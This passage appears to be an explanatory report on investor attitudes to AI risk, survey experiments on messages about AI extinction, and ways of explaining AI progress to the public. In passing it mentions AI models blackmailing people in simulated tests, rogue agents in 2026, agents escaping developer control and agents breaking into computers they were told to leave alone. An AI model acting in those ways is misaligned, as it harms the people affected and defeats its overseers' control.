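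The chance of extinction matters to such a fund when it decides whether to use its influence to make extinction less likely, even though it doesn't affect the fund's choice between shares and bonds. For a fund worth $1 trillion, lowering the chance by one percentage point would raise the expected value of its holdings by up to $10 billion. The fund's future pensioners presumably also care about their own survival, apart from any financial gain.

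Two things weaken the argument in practice. A fund that campaigns for safer AI pays the whole cost of the campaign but shares the benefit with all other investors. Job losses can also raise share prices, so the fund could gain from layoffs among the workers whose pensions it will pay.

At Anthropic, outside shareholders also have almost no power. Zvi explains that a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. A separate trust, which holds no financial stake, will choose most of the board. This could keep impatient investors from weakening safety, but it also means that worried investors can't insist on it. Anthropic told buyers not to see the investment in "purely transactional terms", and they had to accept that the founders would decide what other purposes it served.

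In 2024 the US union federation AFL-CIO backed shareholder proposals that asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they use AI and what ethical guidelines they follow. Both proposals failed, but they won about 37% of the votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix, which is high for requests that management opposed. The proposals were mainly about workers, discrimination and creative rights, so the votes show that many large investors want to know more about AI's ordinary harms, but give little evidence of how many worry about losing control of it.

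### Fear of a bubble is a different fear

Many investors say they worry about AI, but usually their worry is that it will earn too little. In Bank of America's November 2025 survey of fund managers, 45% named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, an unlikely event that would do great damage to markets. On balance, the managers surveyed also thought that companies were investing too much.

Investors who fear a bubble expect AI to disappoint, while those who fear mass unemployment or a loss of control expect it to work, perhaps too well. Either fear can lead an investor to sell, but the two call for different evidence. A report that AI systems were improving more slowly than expected would strengthen the fear of a bubble and ease the fear of harm to society. Surveys of fund managers seldom separate the two, although pollsters could ask one question about how likely AI shares are to halve because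 profits disappoint, and another about how likely AI is to cause a disaster.

News coverage of the listing was mostly about the first fear. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day on worries about the outlook for AI. The analyst Bob O'Donnell called the listing a step towards "reassuring the market about the potential for AI". Senator Elizabeth Warren had warned Amodei in October that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. That harm to society would come from the shares, and could happen even if the technology were harmless.

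The Conference Board, a business research group, found in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72% of companies in the index reported at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The most common was damage to the company's reputation, which 38% mentioned, while 20% mentioned cybersecurity. A retailer that lists AI as a risk may only be worried about a chatbot insulting customers. The increase strongly suggests that company lawyers now think about AI, but it is poor evidence that anyone expects a catastrophe.

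A few well-known investors speak of catastrophe. In May 2025 the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones told CNBC that AI posed a threat to humanity within our lifetimes. He had been to a small conference with leading AI developers, one of whom said he was buying land, cattle and chickens in case of trouble. That October, Jones told CNBC that conditions were right for share prices to rise much further before the boom ended. The two statements are consistent, since he could expect a rally over the next year and a disaster some time after it. But anyone who tried to infer his views from his investments would have missed his warning about the threat to humanity.

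Amodei's announcement of a delay in late November was a small test of what Anthropic's investors fear. Those who cared only about the race with OpenAI had reason to sell, and those who feared an accident had reason to buy. Anthropic's shares rose sharply that day, but so did AI shares in general, and the investment website Motley Fool wrote that Amodei's essay was not driving the price. It did report that investors seemed relieved because the delay made a clash with regulators less likely.

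## Which messages about AI risk change minds

Nobody can tell how much Anthropic's warning about existential risk influenced the people who bought its shares, because there was no comparable group of buyers who hadn't seen it. Experiments avoid this problem by showing a message to only some of the participants. Several researchers have tested messages about AI risk this way since 2023, mostly on American adults paid to answer online surveys.

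### What a message experiment can show

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an article about extinction makes people more worried. She recruits 1,000 people and randomly assigns 500 of them to read it. If 50% of the readers and 40% of the others then say they are worried, the article probably caused the difference, since chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 6 points. Letting people choose whether to read the article would bias the result, because people who are already worried are more likely to choose it.

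Some studies question the same people before and after a message but have no comparison group. Their evidence is weaker because people may think harder about a question the second time or guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Adding a comparison group that answers the same questions twice but reads something neutral in between cancels out most of these effects.

A message can change what people believe, how much they worry, which policies they support or what they do, and changing one does not necessarily change the others. Someone might raise her estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 5% to 20% and still never write to her senator. An effect measured a minute after reading may also fade within days. Researchers can check whether it lasts by questioning both those who read the message and those who didn't again weeks later, but most studies of AI messages have not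 done this.

The Existential Risk Observatory tested articles and videos in its early survey rounds, but its April 2023 groups had only 50 people each, so the results for two articles would have to differ by nearly 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that people in the Observatory's past studies who were aware of the risk, and some who weren't, often supported far-reaching regulation such as a government-mandated pause. This doesn't show that awareness increases support, because people who already favour strict rules may read more about the dangers of AI.

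### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find messages that would make people likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

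Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and were the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth of six themes.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking of these 18 messages should be fairly reliable. The ranking of the six themes is less reliable because each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could lower a theme's score. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the user doubt what was real, did so badly that the theme scored below zero. People picked the other two mental health messages, taken together, as best about as often as worst.

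The paper's text gives no effect sizes. The test also had no group that saw no message, so it couldn't measure the most useful effect, which is how many more people would act after seeing a message. Suppose the best message about jobs would persuade 3 people in 1,000 to sign a petition and the best one about extinction would persuade 2. The ranking could look the same if the numbers were 300 and 20. Some messages would rank highest even if none of them would persuade anyone.

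Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that messages about jobs and children have the highest potential to mobilise people. But their respondents only judged which messages would move them, and the study didn't measure whether they acted, for example by signing a petition. The researchers' focus groups also give reason to doubt the conclusion about jobs, because participants cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test is good evidence that people find messages about jobs more compelling than messages about extinction, but weak evidence that those messages would lead them to act.

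The paper also looks at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when AI leaders signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news reports about the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, and searches for "AI regulation" also rose. Searches show what people did, but searching is far from political action, and a campaign can't produce a news story like Raine's at will.

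Messages about mass death don't always fail. Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilised the public. They say it worked because many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover. If they are right, the rogue agents of summer 2026 may have given people something closer to an experience of the danger. The message test took place nine months earlier, so its result for existential risk may be out of date.

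### One evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded.

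In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered both times. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median is the midpoint of a range, so here it could only stay the same or move by 20 points. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

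| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers probably moved most because they were hearing many of the arguments for the first time. The result for experts is based on ten people. Two lowered their estimates and eight didn't change them. Even if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as people who knew "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would do so.

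*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a larger survey of specialists, found a similar result. AI experts rated their agreement with various statements before and after a short reading, and none of the readings changed their beliefs significantly. A short reading is a weaker test than an hour of discussion, but both results suggest that people who already know the arguments seldom change their minds when they hear them again.

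The Harvard audience wasn't typical of the public. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already 50% when they arrived. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. About 180 people came, and 40 answered only the first survey. Some of those 40 may have been less impressed than the people who answered both.

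Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. An hour of new arguments can make people realise how little they knew, so some attendees may have called themselves beginners because the talk had changed their minds. This would exaggerate the contrast between newcomers and experts.

The event had no control group. It almost certainly caused the change, since little else could have shifted so many estimates in an hour, but Soares's arguments may not have been the reason. Although people answered anonymously, some may have wanted to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. Sending a random half of the audience to hear a critic of Soares instead would have helped to separate the effect of his arguments from the effect of listening to any confident speaker. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but nobody checked whether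 the increase lasted.

### Alarming articles and human-like words

Many critics of AI coverage say that phrases like "the model thinks" mislead readers about what AI is and how dangerous it could be. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They randomly assigned 815 American adults with no background in computer science to read one of five packets of articles.

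Four packets neutrally explained language models or recommendation systems, with a human-like and a plain version for each subject. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think", and the plain version said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The fifth packet, which 97 people read, contained three unedited excerpts about severe risks to society: an overview of AI catastrophes, a newspaper story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, and a report on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations.

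The human-like wording made no substantial difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, and the data favoured no effect on 12 of them. The data were inconclusive on the other outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

The articles about severe risks did change people's views. In the table, the neutral column averages the four neutral packets.

| Agreement, on five-point scales | Change after the warnings | Change after neutral articles | Difference |
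|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact on society | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Testing can prevent harm from AI | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

For the packet of warnings, Hou and colleagues analysed only the change from before to after. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect versus no effect. The factors were about 147,000 for AI's impact on society and 37 for safety testing, both strong evidence of an effect. The result for loss of control was inconclusive.

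The comparison with the neutral packets suggests that the warnings increased fear of losing control. The questions about control were more extreme after reading than before, such as whether humans may become unable to turn off advanced AI, so agreement fell in every group. It fell least among people who had read the warnings. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the difference shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 points when the comparison includes only people who read about language models.

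A half-point difference is equivalent to half of the readers moving one step on the scale. Hou and colleagues consider an effect of that size small but meaningful, and it took seven or eight pages of reading to produce. They also excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong. People who only glance at the same articles would probably change their minds less.

The warnings had no effect on whether people expected AI to replace human workers. The excerpts were mainly about other dangers, which suggests that readers responded to what the articles said rather than becoming gloomier about AI in general.

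### Telling people that AI will come soon

Campaigners often assume that people would demand action if they knew how soon transformative AI might arrive. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 US adults, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Three random groups each read a forecast with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060) by which transformative AI would take people's jobs, and a control group read none.

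The forecasts hardly changed which policies people supported. Menon and Zhang asked about retraining workers, limiting automation and paying a universal basic income. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more worried than the control group about unemployment caused by technology, but no more in favour of these policies.

An earlier date didn't reliably cause more worry either. ScienceBlog reports that people who read the 2060 forecast were more worried about near-term job losses, and discusses the finding as a problem of credibility. When Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, many people may have found it hard to believe that AI could transform the job market within two years. A forecast for 2060 is easier to accept and may have been enough to start people thinking about their own jobs.

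The experiment could have missed small effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and support for a policy had to differ by nearly 6 percentage points between two groups to stand out from chance. The experiment also took place before AI agents could do much work on their own, so people might find a two-year forecast more believable now. And it was about jobs, so it can't show how people would react to hearing that extinction is possible within a few years.

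### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A *Washington Post* article made a similar complaint the following week, according to *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial. The critics worry that attention is limited. If a regulator with ten employees spends the year on superintelligence, nobody there will investigate software that rejects job applicants because of their race.

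*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest test of this idea. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Randomly assigned groups read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation) or about its benefits. A control group read nothing.

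The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These were the changes relative to the control group:

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
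| AI is capable of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would have a large impact (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, but after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested, only the first was clearly significant. The single decrease, −0.42, just missed the usual threshold, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. The third experiment, designed partly to check that result, found no decrease. Its margin of error runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, so any distraction is probably slight.

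*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the result and objects only to Hoes calling extinction fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

Her caution is justified, because the ratings didn't make people choose. A person can rate both extinction and biased software 8 out of 10, but a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to pick. Asking people to divide a fixed budget between the two problems would have been a harder test. But it would still show only how individuals set priorities, and many critics are more concerned about governments and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise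 and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

The critics also need evidence of cause and effect. Some say that talk of extinction creates hype and draws investment into AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. It also accepts that a message could distract people if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms. Hoes and Gilardi's results make it unlikely that ordinary headlines distract people, but nobody has run a comparable test on government priorities.

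### How long the effects last

Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinions in the same sitting as the message. Their results are therefore upper estimates of the effect that would remain a month later, unless people then read more about the subject or discussed it with friends.

Measuring any remaining effect would take a large study. Suppose the half-point effect of Hou and colleagues' articles had shrunk to a tenth of a point after a month. If people's answers typically vary by about one point, a researcher would have a good chance of detecting that effect only if roughly 1,600 people in each group came back.

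### Mobilising people and informing them

Extinction was the least compelling theme in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, but messages about extinction and other catastrophes changed people's beliefs in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Hou and colleagues. These findings are compatible because a warning can convince people that a danger is real without giving them any idea what to do about it, and most voters who think extinction is likely still prioritize other issues.

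The studies agree more on two other points. First, a message's topic seems to matter more than its wording. Human-like wording made no difference, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of the appeal. Second, beliefs change more easily than views on policy. Menon and Zhang's forecasts raised worry but not support for government action, although their study tested only policies about jobs. Support for AI safety rules may have little room to grow, because most Americans already want more regulation. It is harder for a campaign to get supporters to act, and no experiment has convincingly measured whether messages do that.

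On present evidence, campaigners who want to mobilise people should probably start with jobs or children. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that this would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, because public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to laws that require safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for damage, and these laws would also apply to more dangerous systems. They compare this with how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy grew into environmental policy. But they admit that public pressure could fade once chatbots have age limits, which would not stop an AI agent from escaping its developer's control.

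A campaign succeeds if more people sign, while an explanation succeeds if people's beliefs become more accurate, even if some of them worry less than before. By that standard, the two Harvard experts who lowered their estimates may have learned as much as the nine newcomers who raised theirs. A mother who reads about chatbots and children may sign a petition for age checks without ever having heard that some specialists fear losing control of AI altogether.

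One message might work for both kinds of risk if it starts with a harm people already care about and then explains the larger danger. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that adding the larger danger wouldn't make people care less about the first harm. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign people to see a message about jobs, a message about extinction, both or neither. They could then count who signs a real petition and ask everyone a month later what they remember.

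## How to explain the pace and the uncertainty to non-specialists

Hardly anyone has tested how to explain the speed of AI progress. Kestin and Soares note that there is little research even on how people with different amounts of background knowledge respond to arguments about AI risk. The closest evidence on explaining growth comes from spring 2020, when governments and newspapers had to explain another quantity that kept doubling, the number of COVID-19 cases.

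### Making growth easier to judge

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three experiments run in late March 2020 with Americans paid to take online surveys. In the first, people estimated the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They pictured a nearly straight line, so their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

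In the second experiment, a randomly chosen half of the participants first read a three-sentence reminder that cases were doubling every three days, and their estimates became more accurate. In the third, everyone read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them made estimates for every third day up to that point, and their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who estimated only the final number.

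Both techniques also increased support for social distancing, though the paper's text doesn't give the size of the increase. Earlier attempts to teach people about exponential growth had mostly failed. Lammers and colleagues suspect that theirs worked because the virus was in the news every day and frightened people. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports similar benefits from short explanations in Germany.

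The choice of numbers matters too. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) described the same imaginary epidemic in different words to 459 Swiss students outside science and technology. The epidemic grew from 974 cases to about a million in 30 days. The table shows how many students underestimated the growth.

| Description of the growth | When asked for the number of cases after 30 days | When asked how long until a million cases |
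|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 90% | 42% |
| Doubles every three days | 67% | 21% |

The students' median estimate of the number of cases was 15,000 when growth was described by its daily rate and 256,000 when it was described by its doubling time. When they were asked about time instead, the median answer was correct with either description. Most students knew that people tend to underestimate this kind of growth, but knowing this didn't keep them from making the same mistake.

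Asking about time also helped students see the benefit of slowing the epidemic. They correctly judged that lengthening the doubling time from three days to eight would gain about 50 days, but they estimated that it would avoid 82,000 cases, when the correct figure was 984,000. Someone explaining an AI slowdown could also describe the benefit as time gained. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubled every seven months instead of every four, AI would take about 11 months longer to progress from three-hour tasks to week-long ones.

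### Which chart to show

METR's chart usually has a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor, so steady doubling looks like a straight line. On a linear scale, each step adds the same amount, and the same growth looks like a curve that keeps getting steeper.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020, *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*) randomly assigned about 2,000 Americans to see a chart of COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. They asked in which of two six-day periods deaths had risen more. Their published results imply that about 84% answered correctly with the linear chart and 41% with the logarithmic one, which is worse than guessing. But the question favoured the linear chart, because it was about the number of deaths rather than their rate of growth.

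The evidence conflicts on whether linear or logarithmic charts help people make better predictions. People who saw the linear chart gave better forecasts of deaths a week ahead, but by then growth was slowing. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that the logarithmic scale helped people extend a trend that was still exponential, because they only had to continue a straight line.

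Whether a chart uses a logarithmic or a linear scale probably has little effect on political views. Romano and colleagues report several effects on policy preferences, but only after adjusting for other answers. One of those answers was whether people understood the chart, which depended partly on the scale they saw. Without the adjustment, the two groups show no significant difference on any of the four policy questions. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* found no effect on support for confinement among Canadians.

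A linear chart is the safer choice for showing the public how much the length of tasks AI can complete has grown. A logarithmic chart is better for showing whether the pace has changed, as long as someone explains the scale.

### What carries over to AI

Doubling times and small steps probably help with AI as well, because they make the arithmetic easier. "Grows by 700% a year" and "doubles every four months" describe the same growth, but most people can work with the second more easily. Trippenbach and colleagues claim that exponential growth bias makes scenarios of runaway AI progress feel unrealistic, but they didn't test whether correcting the bias would change that.

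These techniques don't help people judge whether a trend will last. In March 2020, Americans learned that cases were doubling every three days, but that soon stopped being true. Romano and colleagues' figures show US deaths rising from 39,014 to 54,256 in the week to April 25, a doubling time of about 15 days. Nobody can take the growth rate of AI as given, as Schonger and Sele's students could in their exercise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public gave a very late date for 8-hour tasks, which suggests that asking "when" isn't enough if people have to supply the growth rate themselves.

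*Microbial Primer* has an example that illustrates the arithmetic well but has the same weakness. A drop of water falls into an empty Olympic swimming pool, and the volume of water doubles every 10 seconds. After five minutes the pool is only about 1.5% full, and a minute later it overflows. The weakness is that the pool has a known size, while nobody knows how far AI's abilities can grow or what would stop them.

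Doublings in the length of tasks AI can complete may also differ in difficulty, so an explanation that treats each one as the same amount of progress is too simple. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. For AI, tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard as those that take 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

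### Admitting uncertainty without losing trust

Scientists and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear losing people's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in five experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a single number, such as how many tigers live in India. Some also saw a range, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

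On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Across the four online experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number only slightly and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. The fifth experiment used a real BBC News article, in which a random group of readers saw unemployment given as 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure just as much as other readers did.

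*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics in a sample of 10,519. Some people react badly, though. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews older studies in which 25–49% of people thought a range suggested honesty and competence, but 8–20% thought it suggested dishonesty and incompetence.

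The sentence may have done worse because it was vague as well as verbal. Readers learned that the number was uncertain, but not how uncertain. When the only cue was the word "estimated", as in "an estimated 116,000", people didn't notice any uncertainty.

This research applies fairly directly to METR's time horizons, because they measure existing systems. Lee reports that David Rein of METR wrote of its results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, is more informative, but it still needs to be put in everyday terms, because people in van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment barely reacted when a range was twice as wide. A speaker could add that the test doesn't show whether the model handles tasks of less than one working day or more than eight.

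Van der Bles and colleagues didn't cover forecasts in their experiments, and they warn that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with. They cite many studies showing that people disagree about what "likely" means, which is a good reason to put a number next to the word.

### When specialists disagree

None of these experiments tested how to present specialists who disagree. A headline such as "Experts expect superhuman AI next year" leaves out everyone who disagrees with the AI Futures Project, while "Experts have no idea when AI will overtake us" suggests that the experts know nothing. Averaging the forecasts doesn't help either, because the midpoint between the AI Futures Project's 2027 and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is about 2038, which is neither group's best guess.

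It is more informative to start with what specialists agree on and then explain exactly where they disagree. For example, Naam and METR agree that scores on METR's benchmark have grown exponentially and that real work is messier than the benchmark's tasks. But Naam thinks METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do in practice.

METR and the economists Naam cites disagree more about why progress at Anthropic has sped up. METR mostly credits AI, while the economists point to spending and other inputs. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, though, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to build a model) wasn't the cause. An audience that understands this disagreement knows what to look for next, such as figures on what Anthropic spent on research staff and experiments over the same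 period.

The audience should also hear how many people hold each view. Two guests on a radio programme make opinion sound equally divided, even if one speaks for only a handful of forecasters. A small group can still be right, so its track record matters too.

### One set of facts for two audiences

Suppose a librarian has two minutes to explain AI progress at a public meeting. She could say:

In spring 2026, the best AI system that the testing group METR had measured could do software jobs that take a skilled person about three hours, succeeding about four times out of five. The length of job that AI can do has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, it will go from three hours to six, then 12, then 24, and reach a full working week some time between the summer of 2027 and the summer of 2028. However, these tests have clear instructions and answers that a computer can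 check, and real work is messier. One analyst estimates that on real tasks inside OpenAI, AI succeeded that often only on jobs of up to about 16 minutes. Progress could also slow down if companies run short of money, chips or electricity, if AI stays weak at work that needs judgment, or if companies or governments decide to hold it back. Specialists disagree about how likely a slowdown is.

She gives the three-hour figure at 80% success rather than the more dramatic 16 hours at 50%, because few people would hire a programmer who fails half the time. The AI critic Gary Marcus makes this objection to METR's headline number in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and points out that reliability has been the main problem with such systems. Her dates come only from the two doubling times, so the true uncertainty is wider than they suggest.

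Her second paragraph is as important as her first. METR lists more differences between its tasks and real work than she mentions, and Nathan Witkin quotes them in *Against the METR graph*. For example, few of METR's original tasks require careful use of limited resources or penalize mistakes. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, AI models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

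Witkin also criticises METR for timing a small and biased sample of people. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. Naam's figures suggest a milder conclusion, since real tasks at OpenAI have also grown longer, though much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

A pension board invests other people's money, so it needs the same facts in another form. Its adviser could begin with the task length, the doubling time and the gap between tests and real work, then describe three ways the next ten years might go. The numbers below are illustrative, not forecasts. A catastrophe here means a disaster that kills millions of people or, at worst, everyone.

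| | Gradual change | Rapid automation | AI speeds up its own development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the facts | Real work keeps lagging behind the tests | Real work catches up with the tests | The acceleration at Anthropic continues and spreads |
| Probability | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Jobs | Change over decades | 10% of the fund's working members lose theirs | Most office jobs disappear |
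| Economic growth | 2% a year | 4% a year | Over 10% a year, unless disaster strikes |
| Regulation | Piecemeal rules | Emergency taxes and limits on layoffs | International controls, possibly too late |
| Fund's assets without a catastrophe | As planned | 25% above plan | 40% above plan |
| Chance of catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 20% |

Weighting each scenario by its probability puts the overall chance of catastrophe at about 5%. Yet the fund's assets would still end up 7% above plan on average, even if every catastrophe reduced them to zero. A board that looked only at this average would welcome AI despite a one-in-20 chance of mass death.

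The adviser should therefore list separately the losses that wouldn't show up in the portfolio. Suppose the fund plans to have $10 billion in ten years and has 200,000 working members who each earn $60,000 a year. Under rapid automation, its assets would be $2.5 billion above plan, but 20,000 members would lose their jobs. If they were out of work for two years, they would lose $2.4 billion in wages. The fund's accounts would show the gain, but the members' loss only as missing contributions. Deaths wouldn't appear in the accounts, nor would damage to people and businesses outside the portfolio.

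The board can also change the probabilities to see how much the specialists' disagreement matters. Someone whose views are closer to the AI Futures Project's might choose 25%, 25% and 50% for the three scenarios, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 11.5%. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology might choose 85%, 12% and 3%, which lowers it to about 2%. If the board would press AI companies to accept independent safety tests even at 2%, it doesn't have to decide which specialists are right before doing so.

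### Dates, scores and demonstrations

A single dramatic date is memorable but easy to discredit. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast of 2050 for AGI is only the middle of a wide range. People who hear only "2050" will think the forecast has failed if AGI hasn't arrived by 2051. The librarian's range of dates is harder to discredit because she says what it depends on.

A predicted date can also make progress sound unstoppable. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises industry leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, for presenting exponential growth as a near-certain feature of technology. Such claims leave out the choices that companies and governments can still make about AI.

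Large multiples can be meaningless even when the arithmetic is right. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends a seven-month doubling time to predict AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". Nobody knows what it would mean to be 5,000 times more capable. If the multiple applies to the length of software tasks AI can complete, that length would grow from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 333 hours, or eight working weeks. That is a remarkable prediction, but people can understand it and later check it.

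Demonstrations mislead when viewers take them as typical. Suppose an AI agent can book a complicated trip correctly 30% of the time. If its developer films ten attempts, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds, and people will see that one. The same problem arises when a safety researcher shows a model blackmailing someone in a simulation. Both demonstrations prove that something is possible, but viewers also need to know how many attempts there were and who chose the task.

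### Are company warnings a form of advertising?

When a company warns that its product could destroy the world, it also implies that the product is extremely powerful. Critics therefore suspect that such warnings are marketing, as The State of AI suggested about Anthropic's talk of existential risk. The evidence behind the warnings can also serve as publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other on METR's chart, according to The Indian Express, though the chart alarms many people who study it. Most Americans don't trust the leaders of AI companies, so a message that begins "Anthropic warns" may immediately lose much of its audience.

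A company can profit from a warning that is true. A lock maker that warns about burglaries wants to sell locks, but anyone can check the warning against police figures. People can check warnings about AI against outside evidence in the same way. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR, an outside group, estimated a slightly larger acceleration than Anthropic had earlier reported, so on this point it didn't find that the company had exaggerated.

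The check was only partly independent. METR used Anthropic's own index of progress, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold progress back, as Zvi notes. METR's money comes mainly from private philanthropies, but the big AI companies give it free computing credits. Naam argues that Anthropic should publish detailed figures on its internal use of AI, as OpenAI has, so others can judge for themselves.

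Some evidence doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. A company that AI agents have hacked can examine its own records, and it has no reason to promote the agents' developer. This evidence can't confirm a forecast that AI will kill everyone, but it can test claims about current AI systems that the forecast relies on, such as the claim that they break into computers they were told to leave alone.

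A journalist can put the outside evidence first and state its limits. For example, she could write that outside investigators estimate Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year ago, and that Anthropic withheld part of the evidence, rather than report that Anthropic says AI is dramatically accelerating its research.
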